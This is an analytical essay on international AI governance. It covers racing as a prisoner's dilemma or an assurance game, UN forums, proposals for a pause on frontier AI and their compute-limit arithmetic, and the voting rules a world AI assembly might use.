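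Rivals can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves. If they face the same choice every year and can see what the other did, each can threaten to race in every later year if the other cheats. A rival that cheats then gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later year. This threat is enough to deter cheating if both value next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. It fails if a single year's lead could settle the contest permanently, which some people expect to be the case with AI that improves itself.

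Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2, perhaps because a developer that rushes ahead is likely to have a serious accident.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A should therefore hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A forum that builds that much trust is enough, even if it has no power to punish anyone.

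Promises alone may not build trust, however. A rival that secretly intends to race gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the other side holds back, so it too will promise restraint. A forum would do better to let each side see what the other is doing, for example through shared test results. Trust also becomes harder with more rivals. Suppose a country has seven rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, and a single racer would spoil the arrangement. The chance that all seven hold back is about 48 per cent.

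There is little evidence on which table fits AI, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the outcome. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. According to Semafor, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind have both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally. These remarks fit the other table as well as they fit the prisoner's dilemma, because in both a rival that holds back alone gets 0. The tables differ in what a rival would do if it were sure that the other was holding back, and the remarks do not settle that.

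OpenAI's response to the July accident is some evidence for the assurance game. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Developers evidently bear part of the danger they create. How much this matters depends on how likely a disaster is. If racing alone is worth 4 when all goes well and nothing after a disaster, it is worth less than 3 once the chance of disaster exceeds one in four. A government that thinks disaster is far less likely than that will see a prisoner's dilemma, and its rivals may disagree.

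There is also evidence on the other side. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public. Investors will probably reward whichever company is ahead. The laureates thought the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies left "limited incentives for cooperation". In September, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Such a system could build trust, but both countries would give up so little that they might want it even in a prisoner's dilemma.

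The two rivals may also disagree about which payoff table applies. If A sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever B does, and B will have to race too, even if B sees an assurance game. Shared evidence about the dangers could then help more than reassurance, by persuading A that leading alone is worth less than it thought. As long as nobody knows which table is right, an agreement that relies on trust alone would be risky, and verification is useful in either game.

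None of this requires a worldwide body yet. Only the rivals need to hold back, and if they are companies in the same country, their own government can enforce a rule. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the problem until other countries catch up. The argument for a permanent body is stronger, because someone has to keep checking that the rivals are holding back for as long as the rivalry lasts, including during any multi-year pause. The body would need the power to bind them if the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, but perhaps not if it is an assurance game.

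### A say for the people affected

Guterres told the Global Dialogue that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures". The best-known evidence for this comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The report examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. A draft slide on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the full distribution and names the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

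| Initiatives joined, out of seven | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The 118 countries make up 61 per cent of the UN's members, and nine of them are among the top 60 AI nations. The counting method probably makes the exclusion look somewhat worse than it was. A country counted as a party only if it had signed the relevant documents itself, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which involved far more countries.

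The finding is also two years old. Governments that want to speak about AI now have somewhere to do it, because all 193 UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue. More than a dozen African countries have signed up to WAICO as well.

Influence is harder to get than membership. Italy and Canada belonged to all seven initiatives and China did not, yet China has far more effect on frontier AI because its companies build it. Huang expects equal votes in a world organisation to give the global South leverage. This is plausible if the organisation decides something that powerful countries need, such as whose safety certificates others will accept. If those countries can ignore the vote or stay away, the majority has little to bargain with.

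Chesterman and Hall observe that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully, and that many will import rules and tools designed elsewhere. A delegation without technical advisers can vote on a text but will struggle to draft one. Money and training may do more for a small country than a seat. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. He plans to recommend a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power.

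Giving a government a seat is also not quite the same as giving its people a say. IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, quotes a UN press release on the concern that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Many governments do not answer to their people, and a vote in a world body would not change that.

This is still the best argument for worldwide membership, because a deal between the United States and China would leave out nearly everyone Guterres had in mind. It is a weaker argument for a permanent body, because a single congress could give every country a say in the founding rules, though not in later changes to them. A body that only collects opinions gives its members little say, but the more power it has to bind them, the more reason the strongest states have to stay out.

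### Expertise, records and speed

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, were involved in the UN advisory body. When that body reported in 2024, the main recommendations the UN listed did not include an agency, but Chesterman and Hall now think one should be the next step. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments build up their regulators. It would not license every model. They want it in place before the first AI crisis, which they think could be anything from a cyberattack to a financial shock.

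The timing of the OpenAI accident illustrates the problem that supporters of a standing body want to solve. UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* lists sharing significant AI incidents as one task of the Global Dialogue. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026, two weeks after the Dialogue's first session ended on 7 July, and the next session is not until May 2027. A permanent office could have asked the companies for technical details within days and warned others with the same weakness. If it kept records for years, it could also tell whether such incidents were becoming more common.

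It is less clear that a permanent body would be quick when its members have to decide something. Chesterman and Hall give no evidence that permanent bodies react faster than new conferences. Huang notes that states took many years to agree on the founding statute of the IAEA, the nuclear agency, and that its members' differing interests often cause deadlock. Staff can move fast only where members have authorized them in advance, for instance to publish a warning without a vote. Otherwise, an agency would have to wait for its members, much as a conference does. It would also have to compete with AI companies for experts.

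Some of the work has already begun without an agency. The network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is developing shared testing methods. Chesterman and Hall want a global agency to host the network and extend its work beyond wealthy countries. A small secretariat for the network might achieve much of this at lower cost.

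Their agency would be permanent, but it would not have to be worldwide at first. They would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies, and they list Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the likely members. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not wait for either to join. Starting without them would make the agency easier to found but less useful in its early years, since the most serious incidents are likely to happen at American and Chinese companies. Most of the agency's work would not require binding powers. Incident reporting is the exception, because companies that report voluntarily may leave out whatever embarrasses them most. National laws could require them to report, and the agency would then only have to collect and compare the reports.

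## How would a multi-year pause and a world assembly work together?

Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI changes within months. At the doubling rate the UN's Scientific Panel found, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks would grow 35 to 500 times during three years of talks. A pause would keep the technology roughly where it was while delegates negotiated.

A pause on its own has a different weakness, because someone has to decide when it ends. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, and developers largely ignored it, as Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) recalls. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing centres, an auditing system and rules on liability. In Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked, "Exactly how long is all this supposed to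 take?" An assembly could answer that question by setting a date or by ruling on whether the conditions for ending the pause had been met, and the pause would give the assembly time to do its work.

### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists once tried this on a small scale. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about what bacteria altered this way might do if they escaped. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. As far as anyone knows, laboratories put off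 the experiments as asked.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. After four days they agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

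The pause therefore lasted about seven months, and official rules came almost two years after the letter. The pause worked partly because the letter called for a meeting from the start, and the meeting let work resume in stages.

It was also a much easier case than AI. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. Little private money was at stake, since Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, opened only in 1976. AI already attracts enormous private investment. The pause was voluntary, and no government had to trust a rival's promise. The participants also had a fairly good idea of how to make the work safer, because microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs. An AI assembly might meet for years and still have no comparable safety measures to prescribe.

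More recently, synthetic biologists agreed to halt their own work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites this case and suggests a conditional pledge for AI researchers, while granting that the two communities differ in many ways. One difference is that mirror life does not exist yet, so no company has to give up a product.

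### MacAskill's one-month convention

The philosopher William MacAskill has tried to design a pause and an assembly as a single plan. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a convention on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would speed up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He sets out the plan in a rough note that he does not intend to develop further, but it addresses several questions that campaigners tend to leave open.

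The plan begins with a trigger, a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, guided by technical tests, figures on AI investment and economic indicators. MacAskill wants the trigger to come before there is a serious risk of AI seizing control, and before one country becomes too powerful for others to restrain. But he also wants it to come late enough for politicians to see what is about to happen, and for AI systems to be of real help to the delegates.

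The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel announced that AI had crossed the threshold, and would hold the convention during that month. As a reward for pausing, other countries could send delegates, provided their pause was verifiable and they refrained from hostile acts, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). MacAskill thinks the main participants would be the United States, China and some European countries. The other countries' delegates would give input, but the United States would probably make the decisions. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter, he says, was almost entirely an American text.

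The delegates would draft several treaties. Some would cover AI itself, including how far to limit further development, how much to spend on safety and how widely the most powerful systems should spread. Others would deal with its possible consequences, such as new weapons of mass destruction or a scramble for resources in space. The delegates would also consider how to protect democracy once governments can automate their armies and police, how people would keep any economic power if their labour were no longer needed, and what rights digital beings should have.

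MacAskill chose a month because he expects the United States to be more than a month ahead of its rivals, so it could pause without losing its lead. The delegates could extend the pause if they needed longer. He also thinks politicians and the public would find it easier to rally around a single dramatic date than a gradual acceleration.

He considers the objection that the leading country might prefer to keep going and take all the power for itself. He replies that pausing would lower the risk of theft, sabotage or a pre-emptive attack by frightened rivals, and that leaders who are already on top have reason to fear an upheaval. Another objection is that the treaties would mean little if the United States soon became powerful enough to ignore them. He answers that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could hand further development to an international project. The first answer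 relies on goodwill. The second would be more reassuring, but it would require the United States to give up its advantage when it was most valuable.

The plan also depends on how fast AI improves. The convention would start too late if drastic improvement took only days, and ordinary politics could handle the change if it took decades. MacAskill expects it to take months or a few years. The experts could also be wrong about the threshold, and a false alarm would make it harder to persuade countries to pause a second time.

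He thinks the strongest alternative is to regulate all these matters now. He still prefers to wait, because delegates would know more later and have better AI to help them, and because a planned convention would encourage people to prepare.

The preparation would have to be very thorough. UN lawyers worked on the law of treaties for nearly two decades before the Vienna conference opened, and the delegates still needed two long sessions to agree on one text. A month might be enough to choose between finished drafts, but hardly enough to write ten treaties. Ratification would also come after the pause had ended, so the treaties would not apply before then unless states agreed to apply them provisionally. Even the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, one of the successes MacAskill cites, took more than fifteen months to enter into force after it was adopted. An assembly that wanted its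 rules to bind states before development resumed would need a pause of at least a year or two.

### Proposals for a longer pause

Campaigners for a longer pause seldom ask for a "world congress" by name. Perhaps the closest request is an open letter published in the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*. More than thirty signatories ask for a special session, open to all 193 UN members, on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jerome Glenn, director of the Millennium Project think tank, argued that AI would advance by several generations in the year before the UN's Scientific Panel could report.

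PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes that national leaders meet at a summit and agree on a treaty for every UN member to sign. The treaty would set up an agency like the IAEA to approve the training and release of large models. It would ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their developers could guarantee they were safe. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Systems with a narrow purpose, such as reading cancer scans, would be exempt.

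Leading models passed GPT-4 long ago, so this limit would now stop all new frontier training. The agency would also have many smaller, ordinary models to approve, because PauseAI suggests requiring developers to get permission for models starting at a billion parameters.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as GPT-4's, and would either leave smaller models unrestricted or put them through a regulator like the one for medicines.

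On 29 September 2026, civil-society groups made a broader demand for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement, and the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that more than 60 organisations and experts backed it. They want governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement at once and investors to stop financing frontier AI. PauseAI concentrates on new training and on releases, whereas this moratorium would also take existing frontier products off the market, giving businesses and hospitals that already use them an immediate reason to oppose it.

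The groups would lift the moratorium once five conditions were met. Independent assessors would have to certify models against internationally agreed standards, and companies would have to publicly report their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. Companies and their executives would face civil and criminal liability for harm. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that no one can reliably control, and restrict the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance. Governments could meet many of these conditions by legislating, even if the science of controlling AI had made little progress.

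On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect and two other organisations asked for less than a multi-year pause. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges limits on recursive self-improvement by AI systems. A world assembly would find this narrower halt easier to define and lift, but other frontier development would continue.

| Proposal | Length of the pause | Who takes part | What they decide |
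|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (1974–75) | About seven months | About 140 people, mostly biologists | Which experiments may resume, and how |
| MacAskill | One month, which delegates could extend | The United States and countries that also pause | Draft treaties on AI and its effects |
| PauseAI | Until AI is safe and under democratic control, possibly for ever | All UN members | A treaty and an agency to approve training and release |
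| Civil-society moratorium | Until five conditions are met | Governments worldwide | A binding international agreement |

### What a fixed limit permits after three years

Most proposals for a long pause set a limit on training compute, but a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as researchers find ways to get more out of the same number of operations. If training methods become g times as efficient each year, the limit permits gⁿ times as much effective training after n years. With g = 3, that is 27 times as much after three years, so a training run of 10^25 operations would achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 at the start.

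The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That rate makes g about 2.8. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost every two years, which would make g about 3.2, though cheaper chips may account for some of that fall.

| Estimate | g | After 1 month | After 3 years | After 5 years |
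|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 1.05 times | 6 times | 20 times |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 1.09 times | 23 times | 180 times |
| Tenfold every 2 years | 3.2 | 1.10 times | 32 times | 320 times |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3 | 1.15 times | 150 times | 4,100 times |

The problem is small enough to ignore during a one-month convention, but not during a three-year assembly. On the middle estimates, a limit meant to freeze AI at one level would permit a system with more than twenty times as much effective training by the time the delegates finished. The true figure could be lower, because researchers often need large training runs to find out which methods work at scale, and a pause would stop those runs. It could also be higher if companies automate AI research, since automated researchers could find improvements faster than people do. *Pacing the Frontier*,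 which was signed by company employees, warned that companies might soon do this.

Whoever runs the pause could lower the limit each year to compensate. With g = 3, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. But many more companies and universities can afford a run of that size, and it is easier to hide. PauseAI would also consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and slowing the improvement of chips, because it expects that dangerous systems will eventually become cheap enough to train on ordinary computers. These measures would reach much further into science and private life than a limit on a few giant data centres. At a panel in November 2026, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That exaggerates what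 a pause of a year or two would require, because dangerous training would still need a great many chips, but the claim becomes more plausible the longer the pause lasts.

Someone would have to measure g and adjust the limit between meetings, so a multi-year pause would need at least a small standing body.

### Which comes first?

The civil-society groups want governments to halt development immediately and negotiate afterwards, which would keep AI from advancing faster than the talks. But a global pause requires an agreement among states, so governments would have to negotiate at least a short one before the pause could begin. PauseAI accepts this. It says that individual countries can and should pause right away, but it does not expect any of them to give up its competitive position for long while others continue, so its proposed global pause begins with a summit and a treaty.

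If the assembly comes first, governments can work out the details before anyone has to stop, but they may take too long. Fortune (2024) describes how 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, and credits them with laying the foundations for the non-proliferation treaties. The main treaty opened for signature eleven years later, and the nuclear powers kept building weapons in the meantime. Scientists can prepare an agreement without a pause, but what they want to limit may have changed a lot by the time governments sign.

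Whether the pause or the assembly comes first also affects bargaining. Without a pause, the leading country can let the talks drag on while its lead grows. During a pause, countries that are behind may delay instead, since they can catch up in areas the pause does not cover. As a compromise, the few countries able to build frontier systems could agree on a short pause, and a wider assembly could decide whether to renew it. This would let the United States and China start quickly and give other countries a say before the pause became long.

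The assembly would also need a rule for what happens if it cannot agree. If the pause expires on a fixed date, any government that wants to resume development only has to obstruct the talks until then. If the pause continues until the assembly votes to end it, a minority can prolong it indefinitely. In an assembly of 193 states that required a two-thirds majority, 65 could keep the pause in place. A fixed date is probably the only rule the leading countries would accept, because it would let them resume without the assembly's approval.

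### Ending the pause

Most campaigners would rather set conditions for ending a pause than a date. A 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", Axios reports. Researchers have since drafted a treaty on similar lines. Both conditions are sensible, but neither comes with a measure, so an assembly would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and how to find out what the public thinks. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore explains why she would leave the pace of AI to a citizens' assembly.

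The scientific condition may be easier to meet during a pause than it is now. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for PauseAI in the United States, points out that most people who understand the latest systems work for the AI industry or depend on it. Peer-reviewed studies by outsiders generally describe models that are at least a year old. If developers stopped producing new models, independent researchers could catch up by studying existing ones. They might then conclude that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, has no solution. Elmore leaves open whether AI would then have to stay below a certain level forever. PauseAI says that nobody should ever train such systems if the problem proves unsolvable.

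Critics see this as a reason not to start. Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, asks what kind of proof would allow work to resume, and warns that politicians could turn the question into a partisan dispute and extend the delay indefinitely. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. "Forever is a long time", she writes, and if AI is so valuable, people will probably not forget it. The pause in recombinant DNA research supports her view, since scientists resumed most of the work within months. But Asilomar's participants wanted to return to their own experiments, whereas an AI assembly would include many governments with no frontier companies and little to gain from an early restart. Grace is probably right if the pause has a fixed end date, and Cowen's worry is more serious if ending the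 pause takes a large majority.

Ending the pause suddenly would also be dangerous. Suppose that in each year of a three-year pause, the number of AI chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. By the end, there would be 8 times as many chips, and each operation would achieve 27 times as much. If the pause had set a fixed limit on training compute, developers would already have benefited from the efficiency gains, and lifting the limit would let them use 8 times as much compute at once. If it had stopped all training, their effective compute could jump by a factor of 8 × 27 = 216. Companies would know the end date and prepare to start training that day, so the race that the pause was meant to calm would resume.

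The assembly could avoid this by raising the limit in steps. Three doublings, six months apart, would spread the eightfold increase over a year, with time to test the new systems after each step. Asilomar also ended with a graded restart. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), some researchers would replace the full stop with a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly and in the open. A slowdown has no end date to prepare for, but it gives an assembly less time to write the rules.

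### Amodei's offer and China's response

None of these designs would work for long without China. On 6 December 2026 Dario Amodei, who had previously called a pause infeasible and undesirable, wrote that if there were a truly global and verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". He put the chances of this at "very low", especially of keeping it in place for an extended period, "but we should try". He still opposes a pause by the United States alone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) adds that he thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment.

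Amodei considers it more realistic that democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. AI development would then slow globally without an assembly, and perhaps without any agreement.

China's foreign ministry replied on 8 December. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, calling for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework "based on broad consensus". She said governments must judge the right level of regulation and improve their measures promptly, so that AI does not get out of control. In the quoted remarks, she neither accepted nor ruled out a pause.

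This reply was milder than the one in September, after Amodei asked in one essay for both a worldwide slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Another ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, then warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). An analyst at the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). The change of tone may mean little, since Mao's words fit China's long-standing support for global AI governance and commit the country to nothing. But they suggest China would find it easier to discuss a pause in an assembly it had helped to design than to accept one proposed by an American company.

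The US government is at least as large an obstacle. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he says restrictions would give China an edge, and in September he also rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China, by contrast, supports some form of world assembly, though it has not agreed to a pause.

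## Who would attend, and who would vote?

On 12 February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, but nine days later it endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit. The US government picks among the world's AI meetings rather than boycotting them, and other governments do the same.

### The record so far

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 drew participants from more than 100 countries, according to the text of its statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), but only about sixty countries signed the statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries at the close, and AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the French presidency soon put the number at 61. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reached 64 by including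 bodies such as the African Union Commission.

China, France and India signed the declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. A British government spokesperson said that Britain refused partly because the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance. Refusing to sign therefore does not always mean that a government wants less governance.

The New Delhi declaration of 21 February 2026 had broad support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that both the United States and China endorsed it, which was probably easier because the declaration is not binding.

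The UN General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the Panel's 40 members the following February, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The United States still attended the Dialogue in Geneva that July, but only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that the US speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who talked about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, counts delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent nobody.

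WAICO has the opposite gap, since China founded it but the United States, Britain, India, Japan and every member of the European Union have stayed out. The United States has meanwhile built its own group, Pax Silica, which excludes China and aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on the opportunities of AI.

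### Whose absence would matter?

The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The rest of the world, including the other 191 UN members, has the remaining 10 per cent or so. These shares are the best current guide to whose backing could make a decision on frontier AI effective.

A limit on frontier training would therefore cover about a quarter of this capacity if every country except the United States accepted it. It would cover 85 per cent if only China refused, and 10 per cent if both refused. By the same measure, the countries that signed in Paris had at most a quarter of the capacity, and those that endorsed the New Delhi declaration had at least nine-tenths.

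These percentages understate China's importance, because a pause fails if anyone outside it can continue frontier training. One training run needs only a fraction of the world's chips, and China's 15 per cent is enough for several competitive developers. If China stayed out, the United States would have little reason to stay in. A decision to pause would therefore have no effect unless both countries took part.

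The estimate covers only the largest known machines, and governments may hide others. It also misses countries that matter because of what they make. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A pause that relied on controlling chip supply would need both. But Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and China would object to giving it one in any world forum. Pax Silica dealt with this by letting Taiwan endorse its principles in a separate statement.

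Which countries need to attend depends on what the forum is for. For an agreement on how chatbots should treat children, the countries with the most users would matter more than those with the most computers, so India's absence would be a serious loss. If the forum only shared evidence, it could do useful work with almost anyone missing.

Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a more hopeful argument that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made at a meeting in New Delhi. He said the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, and could govern AI if it felt enough pressure to act. Countries other than the United States and China do have nearly four-fifths of the world's people and a little over half of its economic output. But they would have to act together, for example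 by closing their markets to companies that broke the rules, and many of them want those companies' products.

### One state, one vote

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and important decisions need two-thirds of those present and voting. If all members vote, that means 129 states.

Those 129 states could represent as little as 9 per cent of the world's people. According to the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 least populous members, from Chile down to Tuvalu, have about 720 million people out of a world total of about 8.2 billion. The other 64, from India down to Kazakhstan, have about 7.5 billion. The 129 could pass a decision against the wishes of governments representing the other 91 per cent. They would also have less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because neither the United States nor China is among them.

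States representing even fewer people can block a decision. Any 65 states are enough, and the 65 smallest together have about 78 million inhabitants, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population and fewer than Germany has.

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that now has more than 130 members, is a more realistic majority than one based on countries' size. If its members ever all agreed, they could reach two-thirds without a vote from Europe, Japan or the United States. Given what governments asked for at the Global Dialogue, they might well vote for shared technology and funds before voting for a pause. The countries that would have to supply the technology and money would be in the minority.

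If each country had one vote, small states would gain the most, since Tuvalu's 10,000 people would have the same vote as India's 1.46 billion. The United States would almost certainly refuse to let a majority of countries bind it. China might accept the rule more readily than its size suggests, because it has close ties to the Group of 77 and would expect to win many votes.

### Votes weighted by people or by compute

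If each state's vote were proportional to its population, India would have about 18 per cent of the votes, China 17 per cent and the United States 4 per cent. The 17 or so most populous states could together reach a two-thirds majority. India and China would have just over a third between them, so they could block anything that needed two-thirds. Small states would lose nearly all their influence, and the United States would be worse off than under almost any other rule.

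Even if votes were weighted by population, which looks more democratic than one vote per state, governments would still cast them. China's government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people without having won an election, and a government elected by 51 per cent of its voters would also vote on behalf of the other 49 per cent.

If votes were weighted by compute, the United States would have 75 per cent, enough to pass or block any decision alone under a two-thirds rule, so nobody else would have a reason to come. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent would not help much, because the United States could find the other 5 per cent among its allies and China could still lose every vote. China could block a decision alone only if the threshold were above 85 per cent, and the rest of the world, voting together, could do so only if it were above 90 per cent.

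The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has used weighted votes since it was founded. Its most important decisions need 85 per cent of the vote, so the United States, with slightly more than 16 per cent, can block them alone. Other countries put up with this because they may need the IMF's loans. They would be less willing to accept such a rule in a forum that mostly limited what they could do.

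Weighting votes by compute would also let a country gain votes by building more data centres, so a forum created to calm the AI race would reward its members for speeding it up. To prevent this, the weights would have to be based on each country's compute at some past date, and countries that expected their compute to grow would object.

A combination of two rules might be more acceptable. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer let its parties tighten their limits by a two-thirds vote, provided the states in favour accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the harmful chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. An AI forum could similarly require the support of both two-thirds of states and states with two-thirds of compute. The United States could block any decision but would need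 128 other states to pass one. Decisions could still pass without China, which would probably insist on a threshold that required its consent too.

The table assumes that every state votes and that a decision needs two-thirds.

| Rule | Smallest group that could pass a decision | Smallest group that could block it | Who would probably refuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 129 states, with as little as 9% of the world's people | 65 states, with as little as 1% | The United States |
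| Votes by population | About 17 states | India and China | The United States and small states |
| Votes by compute | The United States | The United States | China and nearly everyone else |
| Two-thirds of states and of compute | The United States and 128 others | The United States, or any 65 states | China |

### What a veto does

A veto would be a simpler way to reassure the United States and China. In the UN Security Council, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block any substantive decision, even if the other 14 members support it. If an AI forum copied this rule, Russia, Britain or France could block a decision that the United States and China had both accepted, though all three have only a small share of the world's frontier compute. Giving a veto only to the United States and China would better match who has the compute, but the other three would resent it,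 and India would ask why it had no veto.

The United States and China already have something close to a veto over a pause, since either can defeat it by staying out. A formal veto would also let them block rules that other countries wanted to adopt among themselves. Those countries would do better to offer the two powers a veto only over the rules for frontier training and decide everything else by ordinary majority.

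If a pause expires unless members vote to renew it, a single veto could end it. A veto could also keep a pause in place indefinitely if members have to vote to lift it. The United States would want a veto over renewal, but would fear China using one to block the lifting of a pause.

### Companies at the table

Even if governments agreed on everything, they would still need AI companies' knowledge to write workable rules, so companies have begun to attend meetings that used to be for states. France invited executives from six companies, none of them Chinese, to the G7 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. The executives, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

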